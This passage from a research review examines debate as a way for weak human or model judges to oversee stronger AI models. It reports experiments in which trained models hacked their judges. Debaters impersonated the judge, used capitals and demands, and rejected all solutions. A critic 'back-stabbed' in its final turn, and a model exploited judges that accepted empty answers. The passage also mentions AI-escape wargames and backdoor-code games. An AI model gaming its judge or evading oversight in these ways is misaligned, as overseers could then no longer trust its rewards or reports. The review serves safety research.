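Carro and colleagues also studied discussion between judges in two further groups. Before the discussion, these participants read a debate and answered on their own. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points in one group and 3.8 in the other, but neither gain was significant. Across these groups and the main group, 324 judges in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. About ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than the headline figure of sixteen, and with this many judges the final accuracy is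 clearly above chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than chance. They point out that the final accuracy nearly matches that of the main group. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data fit complete transfer and no transfer about equally well.

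Requiring each debater to stay consistent with the matching general belief probably favoured the honest side. In the aircraft example, the false side had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed while its opponent described Concorde. A liar free to choose would look for a claim that was easier to defend. On the other hand, the judges had no certified quotations and were told not to look anything up, so they had to weigh one debater's assertions against the other's.

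### Panels of judges and model judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by sorting 216 of the individual judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and taking each group's majority vote. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant. The group results reuse the individual judges' answers, so they don't independently confirm the main result.

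The groups also illustrate the theoretical worry about errors that jurors share. After the debate, a group's majority was right 83% of the time if most members had started with a true general belief, but only 42% of the time if most had started with a false one. A developer who could recruit judges with sound background beliefs would benefit from having them vote, but such judges are hard to identify on questions that nobody understands.

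Discussion did not significantly change accuracy. When groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1% among people who discussed the question with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements.

Carro and colleagues then gave the same debates to model judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not significant. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The commercial models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate but could still become confused.

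Carro and colleagues made model judges start out wrong by instructing them to hold the false general belief. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models both to answer authentically from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction, which a person with a mistaken belief has not been given.

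Panels of models also mostly failed to help. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. However, discussion among seven judges drawn from several models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the gain may have come from either the mix of models or the personas.

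### Verdicts that follow style

Debaters in these experiments mostly argued in whatever way came naturally to them. A debater trained to win would also learn which ways of arguing please the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much a debater could gain from four of them:

- *anchoring*, which keeps referring back to the facts presented first
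- *fallacies*, such as a false choice between two options
- *jargon*, which makes a point sound expert without adding to it
- *verbosity*, which uses more words and detail than the point needs

The experiment used 68 debates based on four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had thought that person guilty. Four of the debates were plain. In the other 64, one model used one of the four styles, and in half of these it was the model accusing the culprit. After exclusions, there were 369 judges. Each read one debate, without seeing the story, and named the suspect they thought was guilty, for a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

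Biased rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when it used a biased style and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did, and the shift is half of that difference. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was significant on its own, since only about 75 people saw each style. The evidence therefore supports an effect of the four styles together but gives little indication of which one a developer should worry about most.

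Liu and colleagues screened the debates before showing them to people. Six models judged each biased debate and its plain counterpart, and they kept the biased one only if at least one model moved towards the biased side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and unselected rhetoric would probably have less effect. The screening is less of a flaw if the result is used as a guide to training, because training also keeps whatever sways the judge, and does so over far more attempts.

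A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the biased style. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side that used it and kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate, so nobody pointed out the padding or the fallacy, as an opponent is meant to do. There is a hint that a response might have helped, since the 88 judges who correctly identified the biased side afterwards had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. However, these 88 judges were no better at finding the culprit, and the difference may arise because people who resist a style are more likely to notice it.

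In the debates without manipulation, judges picked the culprit 51% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged without a debate and none with a single adviser, so their study can't show whether debate helped. They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second, and they attribute this difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may only reflect which mysteries were harder.

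### What a trained debater would find

Carro and colleagues measured a gain over what people believed beforehand, and Liu and colleagues measured how far style can move a verdict. A developer who wants to train on human verdicts needs to know how these effects compare. Among the 324 judges who answered the question they had read a debate about, the true side won about 59% of the time, nine points more than an even split. The biased styles in the detective debates also moved verdicts by about nine points. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that with judges like these, a debater would gain about as much from style as from arguing the true side.

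That would not necessarily ruin the training. If both debaters are copies of one model, both learn the same tricks, and a trick that works equally well for either side cancels out. The dangerous tricks help a false case more than a true one. Liu and colleagues gave each style to both sides, but their main analysis combines the two sides in a single figure, so it doesn't show whether any style helped the false side more.

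One possible safeguard is to discard verdicts that judges are unsure of. This works reasonably well in Carro and colleagues' data, where accuracy was 61% across a pooled sample of judges who had read debates and 75% among the most confident quarter or so. But in the detective debates, the judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were somewhat more likely to have sided with the biased speaker. If that pattern is general, filtering by confidence would keep some of the verdicts that rhetoric had influenced most.

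Debate might help more with better judges. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the right answer after every debate and worked at the task for months, and the better half of them were right at least 90% of the time. The participants in the two 2026 studies judged only one debate each, and Liu and colleagues' software allowed them to finish it in little more than a minute. An AI company supervising its own research would presumably choose and train its judges, so the low accuracies in 2026 may reflect hurried, inexperienced judges more than the abilities of people in general. But even Michael and colleagues' skilled judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

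Bad results from weak debaters are more informative than good ones. If a model told to use jargon can shift a verdict, a model trained for thousands of rounds to win can presumably do at least as much. A good result may not hold against stronger debaters, because the dishonest debaters may have failed only for lack of skill. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility about their own experiment. Their honest debaters had room to improve too, having missed helpful evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. More skill would improve both sides, and none of these experiments can show which would improve more.

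Some of the failures that theorists fear most also cannot occur in short debates. Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscated arguments, but their debates averaged about 1,000 words, and a few quoted passages were usually enough to settle the question. Carro and colleagues' debates had at most 600 words. Neither length is enough for an argument with a hundred steps and one hidden flaw. The judges also had the skill to follow the decisive step and lacked only facts.

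For current models, these experiments lack a comparison with other ways of using the judge's time. Judges could have settled many of Carro and colleagues' questions with a few minutes on a search engine, and Michael and colleagues' questions by reading the story. Outperforming a single adviser who lies half of the time is a lower standard than outperforming those options, and it doesn't show that debate is worth using in the near term. Answering the question about skill requires debaters who have practised against a judge until they stop improving. Most researchers who study such training have used models as judges because people are too slow.

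## Experiments with weaker models as judges

Researchers can study how skill affects a debate without the expense of training debaters to win. They prompt models of different strengths to argue in front of a weaker model that acts as judge, then vary either the debaters or the judge while keeping the other fixed. The models in the experiments below were given instructions but were not trained on the outcomes of their debates. The results therefore show how much existing models help a judge when prompted to debate, but not what debaters would learn to do if they were rewarded for winning.

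### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported a clear early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used the hidden-text setting. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science fiction story and argued about it for three rounds, supporting their claims with verified quotations. Each debater drafted sixteen versions of every speech, and another copy of the model chose the most persuasive. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help. The figures for human judges were 88%, 78% and 60%.

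Khan and colleagues also ranked twenty debaters, built from four models, by how often they won. Judges were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive. On these stories, persuasive skill helped the honest side of a debate more than the dishonest side, a question the experiments with human debaters had left open. This result calls for caution because choosing the best of sixteen drafts puts much less pressure on a debater than training does. The models had also learned honesty in their ordinary training and tended to concede when told to defend a wrong answer, which makes judging easy. Khan and colleagues reduced this tendency by using tempting wrong answers.

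Much of the gain seems to have come from the quotations. Model judges did best with quotations alone, less well with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with people. This suggests that the debaters helped mainly by supplying evidence rather than by helping the judge weigh it.

The benefit disappeared when Khan and colleagues took away the hidden text. On general exam questions, debates between copies of GPT-4 did not improve the answers of Claude 2, a weaker model from Anthropic. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

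### Judges who can see the whole problem

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared judges that lacked information with judges that lacked ability. In three of the nine tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had all the information the debaters had. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 did the arguing.

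Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But the consultant again defended a wrong answer half the time, and it is harder to beat the same judge answering alone. When there was a hidden article, debate did so for every judge except the weakest, although simply giving the judge the article worked better still. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
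|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (the same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that the Gemini Pro 1.5 result is of little use for assessing oversight because judge and debaters were equally able. Of the two remaining judges, which were in the range where debate is supposed to work, one benefited slightly. Carro and colleagues likewise suspect that some of their model judges were too close in ability to the debaters. Ordinary training may also partly explain the weak results, since it gives models a lot of practice at answering questions and probably little at judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest training models to judge debates, which might produce gains that did not appear in their experiment.

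Assigning sides at random is also unrealistic, because a developer would normally ask a model for the answer it considers best. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Consultants convinced judges about as easily when they were wrong as when they were right. In debates, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones. Because most answers were right, average accuracy did not improve. In training, rejecting more wrong answers may still be worth losing a few right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

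### When a critic helps

Newer models have produced better results on tasks where nothing is hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used competitive-programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than the older kind of consultancy because the proposer never had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

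Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who always agrees. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves them all. Accuracy is 75%, although the judge has caught none of the errors. F1 is calculated separately for each kind of verdict:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

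For the verdict "right", precision is the share of approved solutions that are right (0.75 here), and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge approved (1.0). F1 is therefore about 0.86. For the verdict "wrong", F1 is zero, because the judge identified none of the wrong solutions. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, or 0.43.

Compared with consultancy, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairings of debater and judge. For one of the three, the gain fell to 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no detectable difference. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as under consultancy.

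Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The judge in one of the failed pairings was gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In a review of its correct verdicts, it had checked the solution for itself 82% of the time after a consultancy, but only 31% after a debate. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairings, including the two in which debate failed.

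Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the results cannot show whether both are necessary, and either could be a by-product of general ability. Both failures also occurred on programming problems, and both pairings tested on the puzzles succeeded.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge*, added competition mathematics in June 2026 and counted gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. Their macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100, were as follows:

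| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
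| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Adding rebuttals did not help. A single critique did about as well as a full debate in seven of the rows and five points better in the last one. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

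Consultancy is also a poor baseline in mathematics, where all three judges did worse with the proposer's defence than with the solution alone. Part of the apparent benefit of debate is therefore that the critic undoes this harm. With debate, gpt-oss-20B scored 6 points higher than with consultancy, but no higher than with the solution alone. Qwen3.5-35B gained about 15 points over consultancy, but only 5 over the solution alone. In the original study's three successes, debate still beat the solution alone by 15 to 19 points.

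A reader objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly balanced, so debate could score higher even if the judge were guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the successful programming pairing, random verdicts with the same proportions of approvals would differ in macro-F1 by only about one point. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful cases, by between 2.5 and 10.9 points.

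The same reader made an objection that is harder to answer, which is that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not an opponent, and called the arrangement a "scaffolded grader". In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. In the June data for Qwen3.5-35B, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that difference probably arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic. If so, a developer could get almost the same labels from the critic alone. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but these experiments did not include a deceptive critic.

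### Letting the experts reach agreement

If weak judges mostly defer to their advisers, one response is to make the advisers' conclusions more reliable. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two different strong models answer a question independently. When the answers differed, each model tried to identify the crux, meaning the premise or step the disagreement depended on, and then kept its answer or adopted the other model's. The exchange ended when the models agreed or after five turns. A weak judge then read it and chose an answer.

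On expert-level exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 57.0% with double consultancy, in which the two models made their cases separately, and 49.2% with standard debate. Jiang and colleagues kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right, so a judge choosing between the experts' answers at random would have scored 50%. Standard debate therefore did no better than chance, even though the judges scored only about 20% unaided.

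Disagreement resolution did better than the coin flip, but the judge contributed little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so accuracy depended almost entirely on which expert conceded. Always trusting the better expert would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the procedure did, and a developer could identify that expert by testing both on questions with known answers.

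Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason honestly, and they accept that neither method protects against experts who don't. Their result is therefore relevant to getting good answers from cooperative models, but only weakly relevant to supervising models that might mislead. If one model talks another into a false answer, the judge sees a consensus that it will almost never question. Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. In a comparison using one pair of experts, disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, while debate led by about 3 points with stronger ones. This fits Elasky and colleagues' second condition, since a stronger judge is more likely to be able to check an argument.

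### Whether better models make debate more useful

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They used four games in which an overseer has to resist or catch an adversary:

- *Debate*, in which the judge has to pick the right answer.
- *Mafia*, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer.
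- *Backdoor code*, in which the overseer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program.
- *Wargames*, a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from the company that built it.

They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They then fitted lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, allowing for a chain of intermediate models in which each oversees the next. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for the wargame, and success generally fell further as the gap grew. Debate's lead is misleading because 51.7% is barely better than chance. A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while a player who guesses almost never wins the other games.

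The fitted lines suggest that the judge was the limiting factor. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. Engels and colleagues expected this, because any extra skill is available to both sides. In the backdoor game, nobody opposed the adversary, and more capable adversaries won more often. This was mainly because their malicious programs worked more often, not because the programs were harder to spot.

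Whether debate becomes more useful as models improve depends on which models improve. If only the judge improves, debate helps less. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the programming pairing in which debate had succeeded, this time using Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had done the arguing, as the judge. The score for consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score for debate rose only from 83.3 to 83.7. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to about 3 because the judge needed less help. This is consistent with the finding that better judges are more accurate in debates, since their accuracy without debate can rise even faster.

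When only the debaters improve, the evidence is more encouraging but more limited. Khan and colleagues found a clear rise in accuracy when the text was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller rise when the articles were hidden, and little sign of one when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues' first condition is that a critic can only help if it notices errors the judge misses, which is a reason to expect more from better critics.

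Human overseers are in this position, because models are improving much faster than people are. Debate could plausibly become more useful to them at first and then less useful. A critic no better than the overseer adds nothing. A somewhat better critic can find the crash-reporting module in the hospital's program, and the overseer can confirm the leak by reading a few lines. A far more capable critic may find leaks that it cannot explain in terms the overseer understands, and the overseer then has to trust or ignore it without being able to check its claims.

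These experiments suggest that a judge needs some minimum competence, but they do not show that a competent judge fails once the debaters are far enough ahead. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B, which gained little or nothing from debate, are weak models that may have struggled to follow any argument. Engels and colleagues' estimates for debate have the same limitation. The debaters' ability made almost no difference, so the poor results across wide gaps mostly reflect weak judges. A human expert judging a superhuman debater would be a different case, which no experiment with current models reproduces.

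The 2024 and 2026 results also conflict less directly than they seem to. Kenton and colleagues tested whether a judge chooses better between two answers after a debate than alone, and they assigned the debaters' sides. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a judge labels a single proposed solution better with a critic than without one, and the critic could choose a side. Elasky and colleagues also used models that were two years newer, and they consider a direct comparison difficult. The later gains could therefore come from better critics, letting the critic agree, or both. Jiang and colleagues' poor result for debate came from small judges facing expert-level questions that they could rarely answer alone, and one would expect such judges to have trouble checking a critic.

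For near-term use, the best-supported arrangement is one independent critique read by a judge capable of checking it. This worked as well as a full debate and uses less compute. But Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with test suites or answer keys so that they could score the verdicts, and on such tasks a developer can use those instead of a judge. The method would bring a practical gain only on work without such checks, such as designing an experiment or planning a research project, and they have not yet tested it there.

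## Experiments that train models through debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so experiments in which fixed models argue test only part of the idea. A developer would use only the trained model's opening answers, so the test of debate training is whether it improves those answers. A more accurate judge helps only if the opening answers improve as a result.

A fixed model also hasn't learned where its judge is weak. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show how little a judge's test score reveals about this. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with ordinary RLAIF, using seven different judges. Several of the judges would accept an empty answer, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:", as correct. The model almost never wrote such things unprompted, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce fourteen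 of them occasionally. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model went on to exploit its judge, the first trick to spread was the one with the highest *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model tries it} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

The judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges (98% against 93%) in all three runs, and the less accurate one in only one run. It never exploited any judge on easy problems. The training method scores each answer against seven others to the same problem, so an answer that tricks the judge scores highest when the judge rejects all the others. Its score is about 2.5 in that case, but only about 0.5 if the judge also accepts five of the others. Judge hacking is therefore most likely on problems that the model can rarely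 solve.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that, on tasks without checkable answers, a judge's agreement with a stronger reference judge on a fixed test did not accurately reflect how well it worked as a source of reward.

### Two early attempts

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. The judge learned from the correct answers at the same time. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The gain seems to have come from training the judge, because stronger debaters did not clearly make the verdicts more accurate.

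In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while an 8-billion-parameter model learned to win debates in the same hidden-text setting. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant instead produced no such gain. After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The consultant's tricks also worked less reliably on a second judge it had not trained against.

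Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Averaged over the course of training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's case. Debates in which each side had one turn, and so no chance to rebut, worked as well as debates with two turns each. In both early studies, debaters also had to defend an assigned answer, so the studies could measure whether the judge improved, but not whether a model learns to give better answers when it can choose its own.

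### The Google DeepMind experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, evaluated the answers themselves, using competition mathematics problems. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who argues that it is wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

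The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. It did this eight times, and Alice's reward $r$ was the share of verdicts in her favour. Bob received $1 - r$. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The DeepMind team had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. They compared four kinds of training:

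- *Single-player RLAIF*, in which the judge sees only Alice's solution.
- *Debate*, in which Bob adds one critique.
- *Debate with a rebuttal*, in which Alice then replies to Bob.
- *Training on the answer key*, which gives an approximate ceiling.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. If the judge approves $a$ right and $b$ wrong solutions, and rejects $c$ wrong and $d$ right ones, then

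$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ac - bd}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+d)(b+c)(c+d)}}$$

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves all 75 and 15 of the 25 wrong ones is 85% accurate and has an MCC of 0.58. If Alice learns to get 24 of the 25 wrong ones approved, accuracy falls only to 76%, but the MCC falls to 0.17. The DeepMind team treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

In single-player RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The accuracy of her answers rose, peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. These were the highest accuracies on problems held out from training:

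| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single-player RLAIF | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

The performance gap recovered, with single-player RLAIF as the lower baseline, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 45\%$$

The 45% corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points, and it is imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were 1.5 points lower, at the bottom of its confidence interval, the same gain would give a PGR of about 66%. If it were 1.5 points higher, the PGR would be about 34%. The DeepMind team report a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

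They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, which seems right. Finding the peak of single-player training requires the correct answers, which a developer would not have on the tasks that debate is meant for. A developer who trained for too long would end up with a model whose accuracy was well below 72.63%, and the judge's scores would not reveal the decline.

### What the model learned to do to its judge

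Transcripts from the single-player runs show how the judge failed. Alice began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary Bob. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, Alice did not start doing this, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

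Much of debate's advantage may therefore have come from stopping one crude trick. A developer who read a few transcripts would notice the impersonation and could penalise it, and the DeepMind team did not test whether debate would still do better after that fix. The fix might not last, though. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one of their fourteen tricks in four runs, the model exploited a different one each time. The DeepMind team also tried two other changes to single-player training, asking the judge to choose between two solutions and making Alice write in short numbered steps. Accuracy held up worse with either change than with the plain baseline.

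Debate did not automatically protect the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, he won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The published results come from runs that limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalized longer ones. Even then, Bob used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. In some runs, his instructions were to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost.

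The DeepMind team conclude that debate training teaches players to hack the judge by default, unless the rules restrain them. A word limit can restrain them, but it also cuts off honest critiques that need more room, and a subtle error in a long research argument may take more than 150 words to explain. A developer could have noticed the hacking without an answer key, since a critic who wins almost every debate is plainly doing something wrong, but a critic who misled the judge while winning about half the time would be much harder to notice.

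The DeepMind team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Single-player training now failed faster. Adding one critique helped, and adding a rebuttal as well helped more. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched what debate had achieved with the normal judge. A rebuttal had made no difference with that judge, so this is the main evidence from training that extra rounds of debate can make up for a weaker one. However, the debates were poor. Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and Alice replied in capital letters.

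One further test instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instructions, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. But this also happened in single-player training, and overriding an instruction is probably easier than removing a goal that a model has already learned. Another test froze Alice and based Bob's reward on the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge of what he knew. A better critic may therefore add little if the judge's verdicts are too noisy or change too little in response to arguments.

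### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either a much weaker Llama model or another copy of Qwen. With the weaker judge, debate training produced more accurate solutions than single-player training but less accurate ones than training on the answer key. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts got much worse after about 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

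The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab".

The solutions improved while the verdicts got worse, probably because training depends on comparisons between solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but they still receive four times as much reward as wrong ones on average. Wells and colleagues subtract the average reward for each problem, so a critic who lowers every solution's reward by the same amount does not affect training. The method fails only when the abuse hides the difference between right and wrong solutions. A falling MCC is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the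 answers are getting worse.

The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | DeepMind team | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard for the model at the start | Mostly within the model's reach |
| Private reasoning | No limit reported | 768 tokens |
| Critique | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, roughly 550 words |
| Debate runs | Four | One per version and judge |
| Single-player accuracy | Rose, then fell | Rose throughout |
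| Judge under debate | Stable for much longer | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

To explain the difference, the DeepMind team say that Qwen could already solve most of the easier problems and that Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. They add that their own models were more capable and that they updated all of the parameters.

This probably explains why single-player training collapsed in one experiment and not in the other. A model that already gets most answers right has little to gain from deceiving its judge, and Lyu and colleagues likewise found exploitation only on hard problems. But it does not explain the critic's behaviour. DeepMind's critic also dominated the game on hard problems, with capable models, until the team limited its words. Wells and colleagues blame the critic's incentive to reject everything and the fact that it speaks last,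 but DeepMind's main version of debate has both features. The length of the critiques and the strength of the judge are better candidates for the cause. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit could test this, but neither team has reported doing so.

Wells and colleagues acknowledge that they used one random seed, left out several controls, and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for single-player training.

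Training has also failed under the prover-estimator rules that theorists designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models to play both roles and found that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. They argue that this reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, not just a lack of scale. Their main model had only about a billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about how capable models would behave.

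### Whether the critic has to learn

The original proposal assumes that both sides improve by competing. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found little benefit from improving the critic. They work with Arcadia Alignment, a research group, and used a cheaper substitute for training that leaves the models unchanged. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker judge gave every pair a score. Gould and colleagues could then calculate what would happen if each player submitted the best of $n$ attempts, as the judge saw them. The chance of submitting the answer that ranks $k$th from the bottom in a pool of $N$ is

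$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

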